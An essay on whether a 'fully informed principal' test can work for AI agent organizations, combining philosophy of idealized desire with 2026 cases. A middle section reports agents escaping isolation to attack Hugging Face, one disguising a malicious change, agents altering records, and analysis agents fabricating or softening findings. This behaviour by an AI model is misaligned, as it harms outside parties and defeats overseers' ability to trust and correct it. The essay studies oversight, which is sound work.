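# Can human principals be idealized enough to comprehend AI organizations that work at superhuman scale?

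## What does it mean to ask what a fully informed principal would endorse?

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an organization acts and whose direction it should follow, such as the owner of a company or the members of a club. Lawyers and economists have long worried that whoever does the work knows more about it than the principal who ordered it. AI systems that work together in large numbers raise the same worry. One proposed test of whether they still follow human direction is whether a fully informed principal would endorse what they did. The test borrows from moral philosophy, where several writers have defined what is good for a person as what that person would want if they knew everything relevant.

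In an AI-run organization, many AI agents work together on shared tasks. Agents are programs that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. People set the organization's aims, but they do not perform or read most of the work. OpenAI ran something of this kind in September 2026. Its paper *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the result, a proof that smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

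An organization's conduct consists of its decisions, its reasons, its internal messages and their combined effects. A correct result does not settle whether that conduct was acceptable. A proof checker verified the Navier–Stokes proof within a day, but it could not answer the questions that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on related problems, still had for OpenAI. He wanted to know when the company had sent its first prompt, and whether it had trained the model on drafts that his team had typed into an OpenAI coding tool. According to his account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer about training.

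Endorsement is the principal's considered approval of the organization's conduct. It seems to require comprehension, which means understanding how the parts of that conduct relate to one another and to the principal's own aims. A principal can have access to every record and still lack that understanding.

Suppose that thousands of agents run a freight company for its owner. The owner finds that the agents changed 40,000 contracts last month. Each change is defensible. One raises the minimum load on a route that loses money, and another turns a daily pickup into a weekly one. Together, though, the changes withdraw the company's service from small towns, and no single record shows this. The owner might be appalled, or might think the withdrawal overdue. No one asked the owner, whose view can't be inferred from the contracts.

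### Why actual approval is a poor test

An owner's approval may not show that the company still follows its owner, because people readily approve what they have not looked at. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked users for permission before running a command or modifying a file until August 2026, when Anthropic began making an automated check the default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

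Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so the rate in ordinary use may well be better. People also reject more when they are asked about something worth having an opinion on. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

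The freight owner is in a worse position than the testers. In the experiment, a tester could have recognized the danger by reading one command, but the owner would have to notice a pattern that no single contract shows. Reading all 40,000 contracts at five minutes each would take over 3,300 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work, and the owner could still miss the pattern. So a signature on the monthly report is very weak evidence that the owner endorses leaving the small towns.

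Informed approval looks better because some wishes rest on mistakes of fact. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that the two are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy. The puppy is a robot that feels nothing, and if Alfred knew this he would stop caring about it in that way. In both cases, it is natural to give more weight to what the person would want without the mistake.

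The philosopher David Enoch had argued that improving the conditions of a judgment makes sense only where there is an independent truth to get right. Fresh batteries make a watch more reliable because the time does not depend on the watch. If a person's wants are what make things good for them, Enoch saw no reason to prefer corrected wants to the ones they already have. Sobel answers that the information ensures that the person responds to the option as it really is. Someone who wants to know which ice cream they like best will cleanse their palate between flavors so that a leftover taste of toothpaste doesn't affect the result. This makes sense even if a flavor is best for them only because they like it most. By the same reasoning, the owner who signs the monthly report has responded only to the report, and we still don't know how they would respond to the withdrawal.

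This question matters for scalable oversight, a field of AI research that develops methods to let people judge AI work they could not judge unaided. Some methods split the work into pieces small enough for one person to check, and others have AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. For any such method, researchers need some idea of the verdict it should help the person reach, and a natural candidate is the verdict that person would give if fully informed.

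### Where the idea comes from

In philosophy, a full-information account defines what is good for a person, or what they have reason to do, by what they would want if fully informed. Sobel traces the inspiration for such accounts to John Stuart Mill, who held that the way to compare two pleasures is to ask people who have experienced both. Sidgwick gave the first careful formulation in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907).

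Sidgwick began with Thomas Hobbes's view that a person's good is whatever he desires, and revised it in stages. People desire things they know are bad for them, such as champagne that is sure to disagree with them. They foresee the bad effects but do not feel them in advance. People are also disappointed when they get things they wanted. So a person's good has to be what he would desire if he had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. But some choices change the chooser, who may end up content with a lesser life and never regret it, so the absence of later regret does not prove that the choice was good. Sidgwick therefore defined a person's good on the whole as what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined the consequences of every course open to him.

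Sidgwick found this definition intelligible but elaborate, and preferred one that included the authority of reason. The remark about regret still applies to the freight company. An owner who has run a big-city carrier for five years may no longer miss the small towns, but that contentment is poor evidence of what the owner who set the aims would have endorsed.

In a 1979 book, Richard Brandt focused on how a person takes in the facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a treatment. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* quotes the definition, in which a person confronts a desire with the relevant information by representing it repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time. Brandt ruled out anything that might introduce someone else's values, including an adviser's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced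 moods. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, whatever the desire is for. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater's craving therefore counts as rational if no amount of information can remove it. Brandt had foreseen this result for deeply learned desires and accepted it.

Later writers mostly argue with the version in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of A's own constitution, circumstances and history. He calls the result A+. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

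The doubled "want" is deliberate. In a companion article, quoted in Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Railton defined a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The informed self (A+) gives advice for the actual self's (A's) situation rather than reporting its own tastes. A+ already has all the information, for example, but may well want A to seek some. Shemmer gives the case of a laborer with no schooling whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self would like to spend the evening on a hard problem, but that has little bearing on what would make a good evening for the laborer.

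Railton also held that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because of what his informed self would wish. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would wish as he does. Sobel instead defends the view that the informed desire itself makes the thing good. The dispute continues, and Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that Railton's facts can by themselves give anyone a reason to act.

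### What an idealization can change

These accounts improve the person in different respects, one of which is information. The freight owner could receive all 40,000 contracts, the agents' messages about them and a list of every town with its service before and after. Shemmer points out that being fully informed about an option may require experiencing it, since even someone choosing between two films needs to know how each would affect them. The owner might also need to spend a winter in a town that the trucks no longer reach.

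Another is mental capacity, which includes memory, attention, speed, and the ability to hold many things in mind together. Shemmer observes that a person can receive all the relevant facts and still be unable to process them, which is why full-information accounts usually add the power to understand. The word "informed" somewhat obscures this requirement. Norlin (1995) makes it explicit by describing a person's good as what she would want if she "fully comprehended" her situation, in intellect and in imagination. Railton defines A+ as having unlimited powers. With greater capacity, the owner would see the 40,000 changes as one event.

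Procedure, which was Brandt's concern, covers the conditions under which the person considers the matter, including how long they have, the order in which the facts arrive, how often they return to them, and who else is present. An owner who reads the file over a quiet month may reach a different verdict from one who hears it in an hour from an agent skilled at presentation, even if the facts and the owner's abilities are the same.

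An idealized principal is the actual principal as they would be with more information, time or ability. Under the proposed test, conduct is within human direction if the idealized principal would endorse it.

The test borrows its form from Sidgwick's and Railton's accounts but applies it to a different subject. They were defining what is good for a person. An owner may also care about things that do the owner no good, such as keeping a village supplied at a loss, and an organization under the owner's direction should respect those aims too. As in Railton's doubled question, the test is whether an idealized owner would approve of what the agents did on behalf of the actual one, given the actual owner's aims and situation. It doesn't matter that an idealized owner with perfect foresight might run a very different business, or none.

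### The dilemma

Suppose the idealization changes the owner only a little, by providing the complete records, a good assistant and a month free of other duties. The owner is still recognizably the same person, and nobody would dispute that the verdict is the owner's. But a month is only enough time to read a small part of the records, and the owner may finish without learning that the small towns have lost their service. The owner would then be judging a sample of the contracts, or somebody's summary of them, rather than the conduct as a whole.

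Suppose instead that the idealization changes the owner a great deal, providing a mind that can hold every contract, every message and the consequences for every town at once. The owner can now recognize the withdrawal as easily as a dangerous command on a screen. But this idealized owner has different memories and experience from the actual one, and may have come to care about different things. Railton recognized part of this difficulty. Giving people the information and capacities that the account requires may disturb their psychology and so change the interests it was meant to identify. Some critics doubt that full information is a coherent condition for a human being, and others ask why the actual person should defer to a self that has changed so much.

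A principal who is idealized only slightly cannot comprehend the agents' conduct, but heavy idealization may produce someone who is no longer the principal. There may be a degree of idealization in between at which the owner comprehends the 40,000 changes and is still the owner. The dilemma defeats the test only if there is no such degree, that is, if even the least idealization needed to comprehend what the agents did would turn the owner into someone else.

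## How far does the work of AI organizations exceed what people can read and reconstruct?

The more an AI organization's work exceeds what its human principal can comprehend, the more an idealization has to add to the principal. The freight owner's 40,000 contracts are a small case, since one persistent person could read them in under two years. Organizations of AI agents already produce far more than that, and figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much more.

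### What one person can read and hold in mind

Most adults read English non-fiction silently at 175 to 300 words a minute. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated an average of 238. They read fiction a little faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Psychologists had usually given 300 as the normal rate, based partly on tests with short or very easy passages.

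Practice does not raise the maximum reading speed much. A reader's eyes rest on one spot for about a quarter of a second, take in seven or eight letters, and then jump ahead. Brysbaert repeats a rough calculation from an earlier book, in which four such rests a second let a person read 1,680 letters, or 280 words, a minute. Speed-reading courses promise much higher speeds, but in a 2016 review Keith Rayner and colleagues explained why nobody can read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

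Memory sets a separate limit. In a 2001 review, the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated that working memory, which is what a person can keep in mind and use at one moment, holds about four items. An item can be large if the person already knows it as a unit. A dispatcher can remember "the Tuesday northern run" as one item, while a newcomer has to remember the stops, the truck and the driver separately. People can understand things with far more than four parts by working in stages and writing things down, but this takes time, and they need to have formed the larger units first.

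### The Navier–Stokes agents' output in reading hours

OpenAI reported that its agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. A token is the unit of text that an AI model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word, so the output comes to roughly 97.5 billion words. One person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need 6.8 million hours, or about 3,400 working years of 2,000 hours each. About 78,000 people would have had to read without a break to keep pace with the agents over the 88 hours they took. Even at 1,000 words a minute, a speed that badly impairs understanding, one person would need over 800 working years.

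With 10,000 agents, each agent's share of the work averages 13 million tokens, or nearly 10 million words. At 238 words a minute, a reading speed for ordinary prose, reading even one agent's share would take about four months full-time. Almost everyone would take longer to read mathematics.

But these numbers overstate what a principal would need to read. Much of the output must be calculations, code and dead ends, and nobody has to follow every failed calculation to judge whether the agents behaved acceptably. The messages would be a more sensible place to start. OpenAI did not publish their length, but at 100 words each, one person could read them all in nine or ten working years. However, the messages leave out most of what the agents wrote. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens of output per message, the length of a short novel, and an agent's reasons for sending a message could be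 anywhere in that output.

A principal who asks how the agents got to the proof may also need records from outside the project. Tristan Buckmaster's question about training is an example. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen his team's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the team's use of its products had helped improve its models. Answering his question requires knowing how OpenAI trained the model, which someone could not learn even by reading all 130 billion tokens.

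### Why hiring more readers would not be enough

Enough money or time could in principle solve the problem of volume, but other difficulties would remain. OpenAI could have hired 78,000 readers, and a philosopher can give an idealized principal as many hours as the argument requires.

One obstacle is that the work moves too fast for people to read. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Merging a change makes it part of the code that the whole company uses. The September figure looks more like a peak than an average, because a chart from the post, which Willison (2026) reproduced in a blog entry of the same name, shows about 17,000 a day early in the month and 30,401 on September 9. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each change, reviewing one day's changes would have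 taken 26 people working eight hours each in May, and 317 on September 9. The freight agents needed a month to change 40,000 contracts, and at its September peak Anthropic would have merged that many code changes in under a day and a half.

Many of these changes are surely too small to need human review. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, human code review had already become a bottleneck at the company. Unless the number of reviewers has grown as fast as the number of changes, people there now review a smaller share of the code or review it more briefly.

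Whole projects have become shorter too. Anthropic had outgrown Git, the standard tool for storing code and its history, and decided to write a replacement. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) describes how seven people using coding agents built it, along with a new code review tool and half a dozen related systems, and moved the company over in five months. A similar project at Google took a larger team over four years, although Newman grants that Google's task was harder. A board that met quarterly would have discussed the Anthropic project once or twice before it was finished.

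People still set much of the pace. Anthropic's merges drop at weekends, which surprised Newman, and they fell below 1,000 a day in a week at the end of July that the company's chart labels quiet. OpenAI's staff also steered the mathematical work while it was under way. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They could choose a direction within days, though they can't have read more than a small fraction of the agents' work.

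Speed matters more to ordinary management than to the test of the fully informed principal. An idealized owner can spend a hundred years reading last month's contracts, because the reading is hypothetical and the company stays the same in the meantime. The actual owner who starts reading them today may not finish until the depots in the small towns have closed.

The idealized owner would also have trouble finding connections between records. The 40,000 contracts form about 800 million pairs, and comparing them at one second per pair would take more than a century of working time. Nearly all of those pairs are irrelevant, and an owner who sorted the contracts by town might notice the withdrawal in an afternoon. But the owner would first have to suspect that something was happening to the towns. Someone who sorted the same contracts by customer or price could read every one and find nothing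 wrong.

In the Navier–Stokes effort, insights passed between groups of agents. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding tool, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group, and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such prompts. OpenAI had also shown agents the solution to the problem without viscosity, which nearly 100 other agents had reached in about 50 hours, and it switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through. So the reason for a step in the proof may lie in another group's records, or in what Codex included. If 78,000 people had read along, each would have seen a tiny part of the work, and quite possibly no one would have seen both where any of these insights arose and where another group used it.

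The agents may also use concepts that the reader does not have. Suppose the freight agents rate every route with a score that combines fuel costs, weather, driver turnover and fifty other things, and then discuss routes only in terms of that score. The agents can treat a route's score as one item. The owner, who has never used it, must think about the ingredients instead, and by Cowan's estimate can hold only about four of them in mind at a time. More hours help only if the owner spends them learning to think in the agents' terms, and doing so may somewhat change the owner's idea of what the freight business is about.

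### The Lehman examination

Large human firms produced more text than anyone could read long before there were AI agents. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, it had more than 25,000 employees. Anton Valukas, the chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, served as the examiner in the bankruptcy. According to National Litigation Consultants Review's *The Lehman Examination*, the bank's electronic documents amounted to about three petabytes, the equivalent of 350 billion pages. At 250 words a page, that would be about 900 times as much text as the Navier–Stokes agents wrote. The conversion from petabytes to pages is crude, and a bank's files include duplicates, images and tables of prices. But even if the figure is a hundred times too high, Lehman held more text than the agents produced.

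Valukas's team picked out the people whose files were most likely to matter, ran search terms over the material, and reviewed 34 million pages, about one in every 10,000. They also interviewed more than 250 people. *Behind the Valukas report into Lehman Brothers* adds that the bank had some 2,600 computer systems, and that Valukas had his financial advisers learn only the most promising in depth. Reading 34 million pages would take one person about 300 working years, so the reviewers must have skimmed most of them.

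The team finished in about a year. Valukas's *Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. Chapter 11 Proceedings Examiner's Report* fills nine volumes and has over 8,000 footnotes. PBS's *Wall Street 'Abuzz' Over Lehman Autopsy Report* (2010) put it at 2,200 pages and described the examiner's conclusion that accounting gimmicks and balance-sheet manipulation by some executives had helped bring the bank down. A creditor could read the whole report in about a week and look up the documents behind any claim they doubted.

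Valukas could leave nearly everything unread because he had other ways to learn where to look. Bankers and accountants share a vocabulary with the lawyers who investigate them, so his search terms had a fair chance of turning up the relevant documents. Witnesses could tell him which documents had mattered and why someone had approved a transaction. Some had reasons to mislead him, but he could compare 250 witness accounts with one another and with the files. He still didn't comprehend everything Lehman did, and he could have missed a scheme that nobody mentioned if its documents contained none of his search terms.

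### Six days with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with one another, although the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how they investigated and where they had trouble.

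The agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI also handed over about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were several million tokens long. If the average was only one million, one person would need about 34 working years to read them all. Three people reading ten hours a day over the six days would finish three or four transcripts of that length.

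The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents. These ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large nested teams. They searched the records for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for the humans to inspect. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. By the last visit, OpenAI let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, about as much as 1.3 million people could read in that time. Wijk and colleagues considered the job completely infeasible in the available time without this help.

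But the analysis agents that helped also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to bring out the most important findings. Reading a thousand pages once takes about 17 hours. The investigators checked what they could, but a message or a line of reasoning rarely made sense without a lot of context, so even a spot check could be slow. They had to defer substantially to the agents.

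One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third devised 56 categories for sorting the messages by purpose, but the model sorting them could not reliably tell two of the broader groups apart, so the investigators merged those two. They also lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they quote. They expect other errors remain.

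The agents' language also confused the investigators. During their first two visits, they thought PHASEONE, a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a phase of some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators. They never found out what some phrases meant, including "binding the forge". Yet the agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that looked too short to mean anything. Wijk and colleagues suggest that copies of the same model, working on similar tasks, may share enough context to fill in the rest. If so, the records may not contain the context a human reader most needs.

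The summaries also tended to adopt the outlook of the agents they described. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it thought the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved of it. Their approval does not make an attack on another company less worrying. An owner who read only these two assessments could easily have concluded that little was wrong.

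The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents involved ran on it. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Valukas, by contrast, could hire document reviewers from outside the firm he was investigating.

The investigators still established a good deal. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out this limitation, and OpenAI later provided a broader set. To test how complete that set was, they drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They also reconstructed approximate times for individual actions and checked their method against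 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Such checks don't require understanding what the messages mean, which is probably why the findings on how many agents took part, which models they used and in what order things happened seem firmer than those on why the agents acted as they did.

Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may be too charitable about the agents' reasons and may make the agents look better coordinated than they were. They found it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much merely distracted them. They do not know why many agents, including all the main coordinators they had identified, stopped at about the same time early on July 12. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, and the agents had altered parts of some records. The agreed scope did not cover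 whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* suggests that AI may be becoming too complex for humans to audit directly. But the investigation was six days' work by three people, which is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Lehman's examiner, by comparison, had a large team and about a year. Better instructions somewhat improved the analysis agents' work during the investigation, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but for 1,300 transcripts that would take decades.

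### What is new compared with a large firm

Lehman's archive was far larger than anything in these cases, but people had written many of its emails, approved its trades and prepared its accounts. For most of the important decisions, someone had probably understood that part of the business at the time, and Valukas could ask them. No person took part in the agents' exchanges on the message board. The investigators and a few OpenAI researchers were probably the first people to see most of the passages they read, and people may never read much of the rest.

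The agents on the message board also organized quickly, setting up teams, a division of labor and their own shorthand within five days. A bank's practices develop over years, so auditors, regulators and rival firms have time to learn what its terms mean. Outsiders had no chance to learn the agents' practices gradually, and those agents were no longer running by the time the investigators arrived.

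Anyone trying to understand an AI-run organization has one great advantage, a written record of the agents' reasoning. Each of the 1,300 transcripts contained the reasoning an agent wrote down as it worked, whereas Valukas had to work out what executives had been thinking from their emails and later accounts. The agents' written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but no bank has kept such a record of its employees' thoughts. If someone could read all of it and judge it soundly, the freight owner might learn more about the agents than Lehman's shareholders could have learned about its staff.

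For now, only other AI systems can read fast enough to keep up with an AI organization's work, and the owner would have to decide how far to trust them. To be fully informed, a Lehman shareholder would mostly have needed to learn things that some employee already knew, whereas a fully informed owner of an AI-run freight company might be the first person to understand why the trucks stopped going to the small towns.

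## Is being fully informed a coherent condition for a human being?

Philosophers criticized the idea of a fully informed person decades before anyone applied it to the owner of an AI-run freight company. Much of the criticism came in four articles, by David Velleman in 1988, David Sobel in 1994, and Connie Rosati and Don Loeb in 1995. They wrote about people comparing whole lives, such as a career in medicine with one at sea. If they were right, idealizing the freight owner may fail before the owner reads any of the 40,000 contracts, because no human being could be fully informed about anything as large as the company.

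Some arguments against the condition try to show that it is contradictory, like being a married bachelor. Others show at most that a human mind could not meet it, though a different sort of mind might. Still others allow that a person could become fully informed, but point out that there are many ways to do so, which may lead to different verdicts. If the condition is contradictory, the proposed test of AI organizations has no content. A human limitation is less serious, since the idealized principal is hypothetical anyway. If there are several possible verdicts, the test can still work wherever they agree.

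### Living every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable because of how the judge would have to get the information. Suppose a woman has to say which of her possible lives she would prefer if she knew them all. A written report may give her some of what she needs. But a report on pineapple can't convey its taste, and Sobel held that, similarly, a person has to experience some lives to evaluate them.

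She therefore has to live the lives, or go through something she can't tell apart from living them. If she does this one life after another and remembers each, her memories change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, and after several of them she can no longer find out what the next would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adds the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If every life includes 1963, the news shocks her in the first, but in the rest she already knows it is coming. She therefore learns how those later lives feel to someone who remembers earlier ones, which isn't the information she needed.

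The natural fix is to have her live each life with no memory of the others, so that every first kiss is still a first for her. But she cannot compare the lives while she remembers only one, so her memories have to return at the end, when she must judge all the lives together.

crazy88, the pseudonymous co-author of a discussion of Sobel's article on the forum LessWrong, sets out what Sobel thought would go wrong at that point. Suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it. A woman who remembers sixty quiet years in one village, and also remembers commanding a fleet, may now find the village dull in a way that it never was while she lived there. The flood of memories might also drive her mad. One could stipulate that the judge stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to the original woman to speak for her would go mad, in which case nobody fits the stipulation.

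Only the step about the remembering judge comes close to a contradiction, since nobody can have a first kiss while remembering an earlier one. The forgetful judge's memory may be distorted, but distorted memories can still be good enough for many comparisons. The opening premise is also open to doubt. Anton Tupa, who defended a desire-based theory of well-being in a 2006 doctoral thesis, argued that a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. People make large decisions this way, such as emigrating or having children, based on what others have told them. Some regret it, but it would be odd to say that none of them had learned anything relevant beforehand.

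In 2009, Sobel still counted the first-kiss problem among the serious criticisms of informed-desire accounts, but he still thought these accounts were the most plausible theory of well-being available.

### A judge with every point of view

Rosati's argument concerns the judge's character, because some facts are hard to take in without the right emotional capacities. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, mentions a person who freely points out her friends' faults. She would need some empathy for them to grasp fully how uncomfortable this makes them, and she may have none.

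Different lives can call for incompatible capacities, so the judge cannot simply have them all. Rosati compares a life of sympathetic attention to other people with a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing between these lives means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them, whereas someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she eats. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person. A judge who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely from one to the other that, in Norlin's paraphrase, she would have no independent personality left with which to prefer one.

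Shemmer puts the objection more starkly. To decide which way of experiencing an event is best, the judge would have to occupy conflicting points of view at once, and occupying one excludes the other. Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds against full-information accounts as philosophers usually state them. Norlin is less convinced, writing that Rosati shows such a judge is hard to imagine but does not demonstrate that one is impossible.

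The weak point is the demand that the judge appreciate everything at once. Campbell concedes that no one comparing a possible life as a sadist with one as a philanthropist can fully share both kinds of delight at the same moment. But no one can fully taste chocolate and strawberry at once either, and people compare them easily. The judge could experience the lives in turn, as often as she liked, and compare them from memory.

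Campbell's would be a good reply if the judge only had to compare lives. He gives his judge an easier job than Rosati's. She has to rate how satisfying each life felt to the person living it, which he regards as a fact about the life that any competent judge would find, but she doesn't have to want any of the lives. He allows that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and hopes that most people would not want it for themselves. He also grants that the worry about a judge without a standpoint applies better to choosing than to rating. Endorsement is much closer to choosing, so his reply does not remove Rosati's problem for a principal who has to approve or reject what an organization did.

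### Asking for less than everything

Another response is to require less than full information. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that what is good for people depends on what they actually desire, and he is unconvinced by the usual reasons for correcting those desires with information. But he also remarks that Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are aimed at theories that demand full information, and that a theory with a more modest condition might escape them.

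Philosophers had already proposed several such conditions. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that they have a completely accurate imagination. Norlin suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati herself wrote of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

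A modest condition also avoids a puzzle about the judge's own decision. If the judge knows every fact, she already knows what she will decide. An owner who was certain that they would approve of the withdrawal from the small towns would have nothing left to think about, and might stop listening to reasons against it. Nothing is lost if the judge doesn't know her verdict in advance.

These conditions avoid the charge of contradiction, but they don't all help the freight owner. Williams's condition works if the owner falsely believes that the trucks still serve the small towns, because someone can correct that belief. But an owner who has not thought about the towns for years may have no belief about them to correct. Rosati's available information would include all 40,000 contracts, because they are on the company's server, but that doesn't make the owner aware of them. If the standard is whatever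 the owner is capable of knowing, it depends on how much the owner could take in, which again raises the question of how large a mind the idealization should provide. Some partial body of information may well be enough for a sound verdict, but none of these conditions specifies which.

### What so much information does to a person

Loeb's objections are mostly psychological. It would take lifetimes to learn enough about every possible life, and a person's judgment would keep changing as more information arrived. Limiting the information to what science has established by a given date would make what is good for someone depend on the state of science in their day, which Loeb found implausible. He also pointed out that people's reactions to something depend on how many times they go over it, since repetition can make them bored, bitter or indifferent.

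This is awkward for Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, which relies on repetition. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, quotes his admission that people cannot keep all the features of their alternatives adequately in mind at once. He advised picturing every possible result and its likelihood as clearly and evenly as one can, and accepting that people with finite minds will fall short of ideal rationality.

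The freight owner would have the same experience. The first canceled pickup in a mountain town might be upsetting, but the owner may be skimming by the three-hundredth. Or the owner might merely note the first cancellation and be furious by the three-hundredth, although the later ones were no worse. Either way, the owner's reaction to the same facts would depend partly on where they came in the file.

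The usual answer is that human limits don't apply to a hypothetical judge. The laws of human psychology describe how one kind of brain works, and the laws of physics allow other kinds. Someone who defines a person's good as what that person would want under ideal conditions can add that nobody gets bored under those conditions. Campbell does this by giving the judge amnesia, so that each repetition is exactly like the first and the judge can't grow tired of it.

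That answer seems hard to object to in the case of fatigue. Anthropic's paid testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session wore on, and nobody would call the approvals they gave when tired a better expression of what they wanted. Fatigue of this kind distorts the measurement of their preferences, so removing it seems harmless.

Other limits are harder to remove without changing what the person cares about. An owner who can attend equally to 900 towns might care less than before about the one where they grew up, because they now see it as one of 900. That might be an improvement, but the owner's concerns would have changed because their attention grew, not because they learned a new fact about the town. So Loeb has shown that anyone who describes a fully informed judge must decide which human reactions are faults and which belong to the person, and that the word "informed" gives little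 help with this. He has not shown that such a judge is impossible.

### The same facts in other words

Velleman's objection applies even if the judge has unlimited patience. People learn facts in some form, such as words, pictures or figures, and the form affects how they respond. Brandt wanted the representation to be vivid, but the same fact can be represented vividly in many ways. A person may therefore have no reaction to the facts that is independent of how they are represented.

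The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. They told one group that the first program would save 200 people for certain, and 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. They gave another group the same choice but said that 400 people would die under the first program. Only 22% of that group chose it, although anyone in either group could have worked out the other description by subtraction.

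Suppose the freight company served 900 small towns and the agents' changes ended service to 60 of them. The owner might read in the monthly report that 93% of small towns have kept their trucks, or that 60 towns have lost them. Or the report might include a map showing that the 60 towns lie along one river valley, with no other carrier for a hundred miles. The map adds information. The two statements give the same information once the owner knows the total, yet the same owner could easily sign after reading the first and telephone the office after reading the second.

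There is no end to the ways of describing 40,000 contracts, and even a judge given every representation would have to receive them in some order and with some emphasis.

Velleman, quoted by Campbell, also raised a more general problem. No actual person can know everything, so anyone who did would have to be psychologically different, and many different changes could make that possible. One version of the freight owner might have an enormous memory for figures, and another might be unusually good at imagining other people's daily lives. Both could be fully informed about the towns. If they disagree, "the owner would endorse this if fully informed" has no single truth value.

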